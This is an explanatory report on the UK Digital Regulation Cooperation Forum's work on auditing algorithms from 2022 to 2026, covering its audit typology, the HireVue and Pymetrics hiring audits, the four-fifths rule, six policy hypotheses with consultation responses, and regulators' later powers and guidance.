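# The UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's 2022 work on auditing algorithms

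## What the four UK regulators published in 2022 and what they meant by an audit

An algorithmic audit assesses a system that processes data automatically, such as software that ranks search results or screens job applications. An auditor might read the policies that govern the system, test its outputs or inspect its code. In April 2022 four UK regulators published a discussion paper on who carries out these audits, what goes wrong with them and what part regulators might play. They wrote it through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body in which they coordinate their work on digital services.

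### The forum and its interest in algorithms

Three regulators set up the DRCF in July 2020: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, which regulates communications and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, online safety. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial services, took part as an observer and became the fourth full member in April 2021.

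The regulators wanted to coordinate because a single online service can fall under several of their regimes at once. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, gives the example of a consent banner on a news site. The banner raises a data protection question for the ICO, and if a dominant platform designs it to steer users' data towards itself and away from rivals, it also raises a competition question for the CMA.

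The forum has no powers of its own. Its founders ruled out a decision-making role in their launch document, the DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the four chief executives should decide unanimously, but their decisions cannot direct or compel a member. A House of Lords committee thought this too weak, and in December 2021 it recommended a statutory body with power to resolve conflicts between the regulators. The government refused in March 2022 because it thought government and Parliament should settle such conflicts (House of Lords Library, 2022). According to Rijo, the forum was still voluntary in November 2026 and had the same four members, though the ICO had become the Information Commission that September. The four regulators' joint work on audits could therefore take effect only if one of them acted on it using its own legal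 powers.

By early 2021 each of the four regulators already had work on algorithms under way. The CMA was studying how they might harm competition and consumers, the ICO how to explain decisions made by AI, Ofcom the use of AI to moderate online content, and the FCA the transparency of AI in finance. The DRCF's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* (2021) made the subject one of four joint projects. The regulators worried that algorithms were becoming less transparent as they grew more sophisticated, which made it harder to tell how a system influenced people or what it did with their data. They also worried that if all four asked similar questions in different ways, the burden would fall most heavily on small firms. They promised a report on the shared tools regulators would need to "assess and audit algorithms". Later that year, the DRCF's *Written evidence (DRG0019)* to the Lords committee went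 further, saying the project would outline a future "coherent AI audit and assessment framework".

### Two discussion papers

The results they published on 28 April 2022 were more tentative than that. The project had split into two teams (DRCF, 2022). One looked at the benefits and harms of algorithms, and the other looked at auditing as a way to document risks and to assure people that a system behaves as intended.

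The first team's paper, the DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), set out six concerns the regulators share: transparency, fairness, access to information and services, resilient infrastructure, individual autonomy and healthy competition. The regulators concluded that firms that buy or use algorithms often know little about the algorithms' origins and limitations, and that having a human check the output is not foolproof. They also admitted gaps in their own understanding of the risks.

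The second paper is the DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022). The regulators opened both papers with the same note, warning readers not to take the contents as an indication of "current or future policy" by any of them. They ended the audit paper with six hypotheses about what regulators might do and asked for input on them. They did not expect one approach to suit every regulator and context. In the DRCF's *Annual report 2021 to 2022* (2022), published the same day, they described their proposal as "a framework for thinking about different forms of audit". The audit paper does not set out a procedure for auditors to follow.

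For the paper, the regulators interviewed 14 experts: academics from the UK, the United States and Canada, start-ups, civil society bodies, and people from UK government departments and regulators. They also explored their initial ideas in two workshops, one for academics and civil society, held with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that works on data and AI, and one for industry. Across the whole algorithms project, the DRCF counted more than 20 events. The regulators chose people for their experience of auditing and their knowledge of the field. This is a reasonable way to survey the issues in a young field, but it can't show how common each view is. The paper often reports what "some stakeholders" thought without giving numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether a complaint came from one person or ten.

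### What counts as an audit, and what it is for

The DRCF used "audit" to mean any assessment of an algorithmic system. It defined "algorithmic system" almost as broadly, to include everything from simple statistical models to machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. The auditor may be a team inside the company, a firm the company hires, a regulator, or an uninvited journalist or academic. Financial audit is a misleading comparison because it is an established profession with its own regulation and clearly defined parameters, and algorithmic audit had little of that in 2022.

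The DRCF and UK government policy used "audit" and "assurance" differently. In government policy, AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and some forms of audit are one part of it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, had published a roadmap for AI assurance in 2021. The DRCF used "audit" as the broader term, and mostly kept "assurance" for the confidence that somebody gains from an audit. In this sense, an audit can fail to give assurance. The regulators thought this would happen wherever auditors had no agreed standards to work against, leaving the client with only advice.

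The argument for auditing rests on unequal knowledge. A system's developers know more about it than the colleagues who manage it, and the firm that sells it knows more than the firm that buys it. The buyer knows more than its customers, the people who are affected by the system but never use it, and the regulator who has to decide whether its use is lawful. Regulators face such gaps in many industries, but the DRCF argued that the complexity of algorithms can make the gaps substantially wider. Gill Whitehead, then the forum's chief executive, described one result in Ofcom's *UK’s digital watchdogs take a closer look at algorithms* (2022): firms plug algorithms into their websites and apps without understanding them well enough, and misuse them.

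An audit narrows the gap because a specialist examines the system and reports to people who lack that expertise. The regulators gave the example of a supermarket that uses facial recognition to judge whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. The managers need to know that the system picks out the right customers for an age check and does not discriminate in ways that would breach the Equality Act 2010. The customers may distrust the technology and want to know that it will treat them fairly. One audit could address both concerns, and if shoppers can choose between supermarkets, the company has a commercial reason to care about the result.

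The regulators said that argument holds only if customers find the auditor credible and can go elsewhere. Many people can't go elsewhere. For example, a job applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool cannot choose a different one. The DRCF also acknowledged other ways to close the gap, such as compulsory disclosure or mandatory approval before certain systems enter the market, but it did not compare them with auditing.

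### Three types of audit

A governance audit examines the organisation around the system. The auditor needs the firm's policies, impact assessments and records of how it designed and introduced the system, and checks whether the policies are adequate and whether staff followed them. If a member of staff is supposed to review the system's recommendations, the auditor also checks how far that person scrutinises them rather than simply accepting them, which may require data on past decisions as well as documents. The regulators cared about procedures and human oversight because an algorithm seldom acts alone. It is part of what they called a "decision architecture", which includes people and safeguards, and the law applies to the resulting decision. A governance audit can establish whether the firm has sound procedures and follows them, but not whether the system's outputs are accurate.

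In an empirical audit, the auditor measures a system's effects by looking at its inputs and outputs. With some cooperation from the company, the auditor can run prepared test data through the system, for example to check whether facial recognition is less accurate on faces from particular groups. Without cooperation, the auditor can create accounts with chosen characteristics and watch how the live system treats them. The *Wall Street Journal* did this to TikTok in 2021 with 100 automated accounts, and the UK's Advertising Standards Authority built digital avatars to find out whether children were seeing gambling adverts. The auditor can also compare a system's predictions with what later happened. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores that a US tool called COMPAS had given people after arrest with who reoffended over the following two years, and reported racial bias. With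 any of these methods, an auditor can establish that a problem exists, but generally not why it exists or how to fix it, so the DRCF suggested that regulators might use an empirical audit as a first step.

The next step would be a technical audit, for which the auditor needs the data, the source code or the method behind the system. The work might include:

- checking whether the training data is balanced and of high quality;
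- examining what the developers told the system to optimise, including the loss function, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce;
- interviewing the developers about how they built and tested it;
- reviewing the controls they added against bias;
- reading the code, by hand or with automated tools.

A deep technical audit may find the cause of a fault, but it requires time, money and a degree of access that companies are often unwilling to give. The regulators thought such an audit might be worth doing for medical screening, where people's health is at stake, but unnecessary in most contexts.

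The last two types overlap. The paper includes running test data through a model under both, and the label seems to depend on whether the auditor also looks inside the model.

To show how the types of audit combine, the regulators used the example of a system that helps moderate hate speech on an online platform. A governance auditor would read the platform's content policy and check whether its definition of hate speech matches the legal definitions. The auditor would then establish where the system fits in the moderation process, including whether it removes some posts by itself or flags them for a person, and judge whether human review keeps the risk of error under control. An empirical auditor would set up simulated users, known as sock puppets, to submit content already sorted into harmful, harmless and ambiguous, and check whether the system handles each kind as compliance requires.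 A technical auditor would examine the system's training data, the criteria its developers optimised it for, and its performance figures.

The example stops there, but it can be extended. Suppose the system wrongly removes harmless posts written in one dialect. The governance audit might find nothing, since the policy is sound and human reviewers are in place. Sock puppets would expose the fault if the auditor thought to write posts in that dialect, and the technical audit could then trace it to training data in which the dialect hardly appears. Suppose instead that the policy defines hate speech more narrowly than the law does. A technical auditor could find that the model reproduces its training labels perfectly and miss the problem, which anyone comparing the policy with the law would see. The DRCF presented the types as levels, with governance audits shallower than the other two, but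 in this example each type seems to check something different.

The CMA's investigation of Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to replace third-party cookies in the Chrome browser, involved all three kinds of audit. Google offered to appoint a monitoring trustee to check its internal processes, which the DRCF classed as a governance audit. Other companies would try out the new tools in live experiments so that Google and the CMA could measure effects such as changes in publishers' revenues. For the technical audit, Google tested whether each tool worked as intended. Google did much of this work itself, so the paper uses "audit" broadly enough to include checks by the company being audited.

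### What an audit cannot establish

An auditor would have to try every possible input to know what a system will do in all circumstances, which is impossible for a system in real use. For machine learning, the auditor has to rely on statistical measures of performance. A platform might learn from such a measure how often its moderation system errs on a sample of posts, but not which of tomorrow's posts the system will get wrong.

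Auditing is also difficult because some algorithms adapt to how people or other algorithms respond to them, which an auditor cannot reproduce by testing one algorithm in isolation. For example, users who notice which words trigger a removal may start to spell them differently, and a fixed set of test posts will not include spellings invented later.

Audit results also go out of date. Developers retrain many models on new data to keep up with changing conditions, sometimes weekly or even daily, which can make earlier performance figures inaccurate and introduce new biases. Some models retrain on each user's own device, so users end up with versions that behave differently, and auditing one version does not cover the rest. The DRCF suggested that certificates might need an expiry date but did not propose how long they should last. A certificate would also cover only the use the auditor had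 examined, because other uses carry other risks. For example, a certificate for a face-analysis system that checks ages at a supermarket till would not cover using the system to pick out suspected shoplifters at the door.

Because testing will always miss something, the regulators wanted other methods used alongside audit, including impact and risk assessments. This doesn't fit well with their own typology, which lists impact assessment as a method of governance audit. The limits they described apply mostly to empirical and technical testing, but using "audit" for every type makes this less clear.

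The DRCF's broad definition of an audit probably also explains a contradiction in the paper. In the executive summary, the regulators wrote that algorithmic auditing is "not conducted extensively", but they later wrote that it is "already in extensive use", without reconciling the two. Each statement comes with a remark that the audit market is immature or nascent, so the first may refer to audits that companies buy from outside specialists. The second may cover everything the regulators counted as an audit, including regulators' investigations, financial firms' routine checks on their statistical models, and even Google programmers' reviews of one another's code, which the DRCF listed as an example of technical audit. But the sentence containing the second statement also mentions regulators' powers, so the regulators may have meant only their own investigations. The paper contains no count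 of audits that would settle this. The closest figure is one literature review's estimate of 62 academic audit studies in English, which excludes audits by companies and regulators.

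## The problems they found, the six roles they proposed and the replies

In 2022, a firm that bought an audit of an algorithm had little way to tell whether the audit was any good. Anyone could set up as an auditor without proving their competence, and people in the auditing industry told the DRCF they feared a "wild west". Auditors also lacked agreed criteria to test against. Some of those consulted found the existing standards vague and thought few could be turned into a test. The regulators suspected that this put some firms off auditing.

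Criteria written for a single sector could help, and work on these had begun in health. Setting criteria is harder for regulators such as the ICO and the CMA, whose remits cover the whole economy. Standards bodies could provide some of the missing criteria, but academics had objected that standards for algorithms involve value judgements, and that these bodies often lack civil society members and democratic oversight.

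Auditors also had trouble getting access to systems. Most academic auditors can see only a system's outputs, and some told the regulators they risked legal action if they scraped data from a website or created fake users. Researchers at New York University who were studying political disinformation on Facebook received legal threats in 2020, and the company disabled their accounts the following year. Some organisations also cited trade secrets to keep auditors out. The DRCF accepted that there can be good reasons to limit access, since people who know how an algorithm works may be able to game it, and firms that can see each other's pricing algorithms may find it easier to collude. Even auditors invited in by a company may struggle, because some clients download open-source code, add their own data and keep no proper record of where the code came from.

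An audit may also fail to help the people a system has harmed. An audit showing that a CV-screening tool is biased gives a rejected applicant some evidence, but the regulators saw no clear way for the public or civil society to use such evidence to challenge a decision. Data protection law lets individuals contest some automated decisions. Critics pointed out that it offers no remedy to groups, so thousands of applicants with the same complaint might each have to pursue it alone.

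Finally, audits differed so much that the same verdict from two of them could mean quite different things. Fairness has no agreed measure, and many statistical definitions of it are incompatible. When ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, the tool's developer replied that there was no harmful bias under the company's own definition. Auditors and their clients also choose what to examine, which the regulators illustrated with two audits of hiring software.

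### HireVue and Pymetrics

HireVue sells software that scores video interviews. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, an auditing firm led by Cathy O'Neil, the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*. HireVue later announced ORCAA's finding that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The DRCF, citing press coverage, noted that the two companies had agreed to examine only one use of the software, and that the audit did not cover assessments using facial analysis.

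ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) acknowledges the audit's narrow scope. The auditors looked at ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scores each applicant's recorded answers and performance in games on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and then ranks the applicants. The top applicants go on to an interview, the bottom ones are rejected, and a person reviews the rest. ORCAA did not look at the assessments HireVue builds for individual clients, and warned that this was "not a comprehensive audit". It discussed the use of facial movements in HireVue's models only as a feature the company was already phasing out. HireVue's announcement, *Industry leadership*, called the audited assessment "representative", although ORCAA had written that the use case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business.

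Much of ORCAA's work was asking people how the software might fail them. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants, and a researcher on AI fairness. It also read HireVue's documents and drew up a list of fixes with the company, but did not check that HireVue had made them. Alex Engler, who compared the two audits in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, found that ORCAA had not analysed HireVue's data independently or tested its models directly.

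The exercise still found a problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue started scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap. ORCAA did not report whether the change made minority candidates more likely to get an interview.

Pymetrics has applicants play 12 games and looks for people who play like an employer's best staff. The company promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting discriminatory hiring. In the summer of 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University checked whether it kept that promise. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the audit. The auditors read the source code and the records of seven client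 projects, and confirmed that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They then posed as a dishonest client and supplied manipulated data about its staff, but could not get a biased model past the company's checks.

Pymetrics paid for this audit too, but through a grant to the university that arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and published the contract. They had the final say over what they wrote, after giving Pymetrics 30 days to fix any faults. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, though Wilson and colleagues say these four did not alter the audit's methods or results.

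This audit was much more thorough than ORCAA's, but it tested a narrow promise. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or look at combinations of groups, such as Asian women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

### What a four-fifths pass leaves untested

The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which a hiring tool selects applicants from different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 42/50, or 0.84, which is above four-fifths (0.8), so the tool passes. If it selected only 39% of women, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail. US agencies adopted the threshold in 1978 to help decide which hiring practices to look into. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the threshold has never been a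 legal rule, and that a US employer can pass and still lose a discrimination case.

The ratio does not depend on how many people applied. With 100 men and 100 women, selection rates of 50% and 42% could easily differ by chance. With 10,000 of each, chance is a very unlikely explanation and 800 fewer women get through, yet the ratio is still 0.84. The rule is also stricter for selective employers. In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes despite a much larger gap.

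A pass does not show that the tool picks good candidates either. With enough applicants, a tool that chose people at random would easily pass. The result also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off score. Men and women might clear a low cut-off at similar rates while men take most of the top scores, which matters if the employer interviews the highest scorers first. Pymetrics reduced this problem by testing its models at two cut-offs, but that does not cover every way an employer might use the scores.

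### Who should do the auditing

The regulators could do more audits themselves, using their legal powers to obtain data and code. This would give them the most control, but some of the people they consulted doubted that they had the capacity to audit algorithms on the scale needed. The regulators could instead leave auditing to industry, which would cost less and let firms adapt their methods quickly. The DRCF thought self-governance was probably appropriate only for lower-risk systems and might be slow to develop, as company sustainability reports took more than 20 years to become common.

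The DRCF described an external market as a possible "third way", in which independent firms would carry out audits using criteria that regulators and industry had worked out together. The UK already had a similar voluntary scheme for computer security, Cyber Essentials, in which small businesses can assess themselves against a standard or have an approved body check them. Such a market could cover far more systems than regulators could audit themselves, but regulators would have less control over each audit. The DRCF suggested that third-party audits might work better alongside regulators' own audits than in place of them.

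The obvious weakness is that the audited firm usually pays the auditor. An auditor that finds serious faults may lose the client, and some of the people consulted doubted that such a market would bring problems to light. The DRCF compared this to credit rating agencies, whose similar incentives helped to cause the financial crash of 2007–2008. Engler noted that of the two hiring audits, the more thorough one came from academics who had other sources of income. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the incentive is plausible. Financial auditors also depend on their clients for money, but shareholders have reason to want a good auditor because they can lose heavily when accounts turn out to be false, whereas a job applicant rejected by a biased tool will probably never find out about the bias.

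Regulators could license auditors, and fine or ban those that were too lenient with their clients. The FCA can already make a firm pay for an independent report by an approved "skilled person". Some of the people consulted thought that making auditors liable for their mistakes would discourage auditing, while others thought nobody would trust auditors without liability. Some also feared that large technology companies and the "Big Four" accountancy firms would dominate the market.

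### The 31 responses

The regulators turned these ideas into six hypotheses, H1 to H6, and asked for comments by 8 June 2022. They received 31 responses to their two papers and published a summary that September. The DRCF's percentages imply that five responses (16%) came from private individuals, eight (26%) from private firms and 18 (58%) from other organisations, including civil society groups. The 23 organisations that agreed to be named include Meta, Microsoft, Deloitte, the consumer group Which? and the TUC, which represents trade unions. The DRCF said that 48% of respondents commented on both papers but not how many of the rest wrote about auditing, so the audit paper may have received as few as 15 responses.

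The DRCF also did not publish a tally for any hypothesis, so readers can't measure how much support each idea had, and it rarely indicated who held which view. Some respondents published their submissions, which helps a little. One is the *Response to the Digital Regulation Consultation Forum consultation on algorithmic auditing* (2022) from the Institute for the Future of Work, which researches how technology affects work. In its account of five of the six hypotheses, the DRCF uses the institute's wording without naming it. In some places it attributes what looks like the institute's point to "respondents", so the plural may sometimes mean a single organisation.

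### The six hypotheses

Under H1, regulators might clarify how external audits could support regulation, for example as a way for firms to demonstrate that they comply with the law. The DRCF expected this to give firms more certainty and to increase demand for audits, which would stimulate competition between auditors. But it might also leave firms less free to devise their own methods. Regulators also can't always promise that a firm which follows their guidance is complying with the law, because in some areas the courts decide this.

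Respondents generally liked H1, and one doubted that firms had any incentive to audit without regulatory oversight. The Institute for the Future of Work feared that firms would use external audits haphazardly, or hardly at all, if they did not know when audits were needed. It wanted external audits to be compulsory for any system that might affect people's access to work or its terms, conditions or quality, even if the risk seemed low. Others wanted the intensity of an audit to match the risk, and one thought firms should have some choice between internal and external audits.

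H2 concerned guidance for auditors on how to conduct audits and report the results. One set of guidance might satisfy several regulators, which would save firms money and make it easier for new auditors to enter the market. But regulators would have to keep revising it as new harms appeared, and auditors might misread it if it was too general. Respondents generally agreed with the idea. The institute asked for a single document that all the regulators had approved, covering matters such as how to audit a system with several suppliers and whom to consult. Several respondents worried about the work of writing and updating the guidance, and one feared that its scope would keep growing.

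Under H3, regulators would help standards bodies turn legal requirements into criteria that an auditor can test. Auditors would then know what to look for, but the DRCF acknowledged that some requirements may not be testable. Respondents supported this role, and most wanted regulators to work closely with the standards bodies. However, several thought that such criteria would be hard to write and easy to get round, for example if a firm adjusted its choice of test data. Raghavan and Kim describe how this could happen with hiring software, where developers test a model for gaps between groups, remove the data that contributes to them, and rebuild the model until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination or a way to avoid lawsuits.

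The institute objected that some harms need a different kind of evidence. It argued that to judge how a system affects the quality of people's work, an auditor has to talk to those who have experienced the harm. BCS, the professional body for IT, argued in its response to the DRCF that analysing an arbitrary algorithm is intractable, so developers would have to design systems from the start so that auditing is feasible. It called these "regulator friendly" algorithms.

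H4 was the most contentious. Regulators would set up secure ways for auditors, civil society and the public to tell them about harms, possibly including a confidential database. The DRCF thought this could provide grounds for investigations and help whole sectors learn from one another's mistakes. The only drawback it named was that the information might be poor or opaque, but many respondents objected that sharing the information at all would be dangerous. They feared data breaches and the exposure of commercially sensitive material and intellectual property, and warned that mishandling the information could damage relations between regulators and industry.

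The DRCF did not identify the opponents. Their objections suggest companies with secrets to protect, but that is a guess. Two of the published submissions leaned towards disclosure to regulators. The institute called regulators' access to evidence essential, and wanted them to share information with the public and researchers in return. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2022), a statutory body that represents consumers and small businesses, thought firms should discuss their audit results with the appropriate regulator.

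Under H5, regulators might accredit organisations to carry out audits, and some of these organisations might then certify systems. The DRCF expected accreditation to build trust and reduce the need for regulators to do their own audits. It warned that accreditation could undermine accountability if accredited auditors did not have to be open about their work. The DRCF described respondents as generally positive about H5. One thought that nobody would trust an auditing regime without some form of accreditation, and another wanted regulators to work with professional bodies. The institute agreed with H5 but did not think firms that offer only simple bias audits would be qualified.

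That section omits an objection that the DRCF reported in the document's opening summary. Several respondents warned that accreditation could be very costly for regulators and place a disproportionate burden on auditing firms. Someone who read only the section on H5 would think the idea had met almost no resistance.

H6 was to expand regulatory sandboxes, where firms test a system in a controlled setting with a regulator's help. The ICO had already used one to advise Onfido, an identity-checking company, on how to measure and reduce bias in its facial recognition. Firms could use a sandbox to check whether a system met legal requirements before launching it, but without one shared between regulators, they might have to approach each regulator separately. Respondents were positive, though one cautioned that sandboxes would be of limited use unless they were cheap and simple, especially for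 small firms. The institute proposed a sandbox for testing how algorithms affect the quality of work.

Respondents also made requests beyond the six hypotheses. They repeatedly asked the regulators to explain what firms must do to comply with the law when they build or use algorithms, and more than one suggested joint guidance where the regulators' regimes overlap or conflict. Some wanted a single place where the public could report the misuse of algorithms without having to work out which regulator was responsible. The Financial Services Consumer Panel asked for a consumer representative in audits. It also urged the DRCF to move faster, fearing that algorithms would outpace the regulators if they kept debating the issues instead of acting on known harms. In September 2022 the regulators promised to hold workshops on their own audit methods and to develop "a firmer view" of how audits could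 help firms comply.

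## How the regulators' own audit work developed from 2022 to 2026

When they made those promises, three of the four regulators already had powers to inspect algorithms, which the DRCF listed in its audit paper. The CMA can require a business to hand over data and code when it opens a competition case, studies a market or reviews a merger, and it can compel people to attend interviews. The FCA can demand similar information from financial firms, visit their premises and commission a skilled person's report. The ICO can run tests on site, interview staff and recover evidence.

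Ofcom was still waiting for Parliament to pass the Online Safety Bill, but it had a small auditing role elsewhere. It carried out technical audits and spot checks as part of its scheme for accrediting price comparison services for phone, broadband and pay-TV deals.

The regulators had used these powers before 2022. The CMA had sent digital "mystery shoppers" to comparison sites to see how people use them, and the ICO and its Australian counterpart had jointly investigated the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The ICO was also testing its methods in "friendly audits". Regulators with these powers avoid the access problems that academic auditors complained of, but the CMA, for one, must open a formal inquiry before using its powers.

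### The Privacy Sandbox case

The CMA's longest examination of an algorithmic system arose from Google's plan to replace third-party cookies with its Privacy Sandbox tools. A third-party cookie is a small piece of data that a browser stores for a site other than the one the user is visiting, and advertisers use it to track people across the web. The CMA feared that after the change Google would keep tracking users while its rivals no longer could, and that Google would use the new tools to favour its own advertising business in ways outsiders could not scrutinise.

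The CMA (2025) later explained that rivals were worried partly because Google knew much more than they did. They could not see how it chose between designs, and they did not trust what it said about its intentions. The DRCF's case for auditing is based on a similar gap in knowledge.

In February 2022 Google gave the CMA legally binding commitments about its Privacy Sandbox browser changes. It had to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the ICO in the design, treat rivals' advertising businesses no worse than its own, and report on its progress. In *An update on our Privacy Sandbox commitments*, Google promised that a monitoring trustee would have the "access and technical expertise" to check that it complied. The trustee's assessments went to the CMA, which also published Google's progress reports, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*.

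The DRCF had expected the case to combine governance, empirical and technical audits. The CMA concluded from the empirical work that publishers' revenue would remain materially below what they earned with cookies if they had to rely on Google's tools as they stood. Few sites adopted the tools voluntarily, and fewer than 20% had adopted the one that runs advertising auctions inside the browser.

The CMA never had to decide whether a finished system complied, because Google changed its plans. In July 2024 Google said it would let users choose whether to keep the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped that idea too and left the cookies in place. Google then asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation were opposed. They feared that Google might revive its plan or restrict tracking in some other way, and they complained that its latest announcement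 had left them without enough information. The CMA replied that it had no evidence that Google planned to do either, and that its concerns had depended on the removal of cookies. It released Google on 17 October 2025, the day Google announced it was retiring several of the tools.

Clifford Chance's *UK competition authority releases Google Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2025) presents the decision as a sign that the CMA takes proportionality seriously, since it judged that continued monitoring would be an excessive burden. Rivals still wanted the information, but the CMA no longer had legal grounds to collect it. The CMA credits the commitments with making Google consult others while designing the tools, but not with changing Google's mind about cookies.

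### New powers for Ofcom and the CMA

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, social media platforms and search engines must assess the risk of illegal content on their services, including how their algorithms might spread it. Ofcom can require a company to supply information about those algorithms, run a test, and let Ofcom watch the system remotely while it operates. Ofcom can also audit the company or have a skilled person report on it.

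The CMA's new powers over digital markets came into force in January 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA can give "strategic market status" to a very large technology firm with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity, and can then set rules for its conduct. It can also order such a firm to run a test or vary its normal service so that the CMA can observe the effect. Google, by contrast, had agreed to the Privacy Sandbox experiments as part of its commitments. Clifford Chance expects the CMA to use the new regime in a similarly hands-on way.

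Under the same Act, the CMA can enforce consumer law directly and impose penalties of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. That could matter for algorithms used outside the largest technology firms, for example if a retailer's chatbot gives customers the wrong prices.

Both Acts strengthen audits by regulators, but neither requires firms to buy routine independent audits. They therefore did little to create the external audit market that the DRCF had called a possible "third way".

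### Staff, workshops and the skill-share group

The regulators also needed people who could use these powers. During 2022–23 they held the workshops they had promised, comparing how each assesses AI systems. The DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (September 2023) describes the teams they had built. Ofcom employed nearly 50 specialists in data science and machine learning, and had rehearsed an assessment of software that estimates people's ages. It had also built its own models to understand how well technologies such as content moderation work. The CMA had a data and technology unit to support its investigations, the ICO had an AI and data science team, and the FCA had set up data science units across the organisation.

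In the same article, the regulators said they cared about the quality of independent auditors because they expected some regulators to hire them to write skilled persons' reports, or to rely on them to monitor a company's promises, as in the Privacy Sandbox case. A weak audit market would therefore be a problem for regulators as well as firms.

In April 2026 the regulators relaunched an internal group in which their staff share what they have learned about auditing AI. The DRCF (2026) described two earlier sessions. In November 2025 staff compared the four regulators' legal powers, and in March 2026 they discussed how to use those powers to get better information from firms, including in technically complex audits. The regulators planned to look later in 2026 at how to run "live and synthetic tests", which presumably means tests on systems in use and tests with artificial data. They also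 planned to consider certification for systems and for the people who audit them.

The regulators were still comparing their powers more than three years after listing them in the audit paper. This is a little surprising, but the two new Acts had changed those powers, and new staff need to learn them. Because the group is internal, outsiders can see what it discussed but have little evidence of whether its members now audit better.

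### What the assurance providers said

For their research on outside auditors, the regulators reviewed the market and interviewed firms that sell AI assurance. They published the results in the DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (July 2024). They did not say how many firms they interviewed or how they chose them, so it is unclear how many firms "most providers" refers to.

Providers' services ranged from light advice to checks of every stage of a system's life. Larger providers were more likely to offer a full technical audit, while smaller and less experienced ones often looked only at governance. Many providers also suggested fixes for the faults they found, and the larger ones tended to help address them. This is convenient for the client, but a provider that returns for a later audit may be checking its own advice.

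The DRCF grouped what it heard into five findings, the first of which concerned standards. Most providers wanted well-defined technical standards that everyone accepts, and a way to be accredited against them. Some thought standards for particular uses would help more than broad frameworks, because the risks differ so much between uses. Many also argued that standards and law depend on each other, because assessments can become a box-ticking exercise without enforceable rules, and regulators need standards as a baseline to enforce.

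Secondly, providers had no agreed definition of AI assurance. One might sell a technical test and another a review of legal compliance under the same name, which would make it hard to decide what an accredited provider should be able to do.

The third finding was that regulation drives demand for assurance. Many providers said clients came to them mainly to protect their reputations, but that foreign laws, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias in hiring software, were becoming more important. The providers wanted UK regulators to tell firms to take assurance seriously. They have a commercial interest in saying this, although one respondent to the 2022 consultation had made a similar point.

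The fourth was access, which in 2022 had seemed mainly a problem for academics. Providers hired by a company also struggled to see its systems and data, especially when another firm had developed the software. Some got round this by placing staff in the client's team or working remotely. Others made sure that the client's contract with the developer gave the auditor access, which the client has to arrange when it buys the system.

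Finally, providers could not find enough people with the right mix of skills. An assessment may need expertise in cyber security, machine learning and the field where the client uses the system. Smaller providers might have too few staff, and larger ones might lack specialists in areas such as facial recognition or recruitment software.

Providers also told the DRCF that they needed to do more work before they could offer assurance against UK rules such as Ofcom's online safety regime or the CMA's digital markets regime. They were prioritising foreign rules, particularly the EU's AI Act. This was a serious obstacle to H1, because a firm can't use an external audit to demonstrate compliance if no auditor is ready to check it against the relevant law. Some of the delay was to be expected, because the CMA's digital markets powers were not yet in force.

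The regulators followed up the providers' request for standards with an online event in December 2024. According to the DRCF's *Standardising AI Webinar* (2025), about 130 UK experts had reviewed drafts of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The speakers included a specialist from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which assesses whether bodies that test and certify are competent. Accreditation for AI was still at an early stage. A firm could also manage its AI well and pass an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 while one of its systems still produced biased results.

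### The guidance of January 2025

The DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025) is the closest the regulators came to the guidance imagined in H1 and H2. In this short article, each regulator describes how assurance might fit its own rules. The regulators also stopped using "audit" broadly. They adopted the government's definition of assurance and kept "audit" for an assessment of whether a firm complies with laws, standards or its own policies.

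The ICO went furthest. It said that firms could use third-party audits to compare their practices with its expectations, which it had published in guidance, a toolkit and an audit framework. It named technical work that outside auditors could usefully do, including:

- measuring a model's statistical accuracy;
- testing for bias and discrimination;
- checking how accurately people have labelled the data;
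- tracing where data goes and whether the firm deletes it;
- examining whether the source code allows people to exercise their rights over their information.

The ICO also looks for evidence of external audits when it conducts its own, and it has sometimes asked a company under investigation to commission one. This answers H1 fairly well for data protection. It answers H2 less completely, because an auditor can learn from this list what to examine, but not which test to use or how to report the result. The ICO had recently carried out voluntary audits of companies that develop or provide AI for recruitment, the field in which HireVue and Pymetrics work, and found considerable room for improvement in how the companies complied with data protection law and managed risk.

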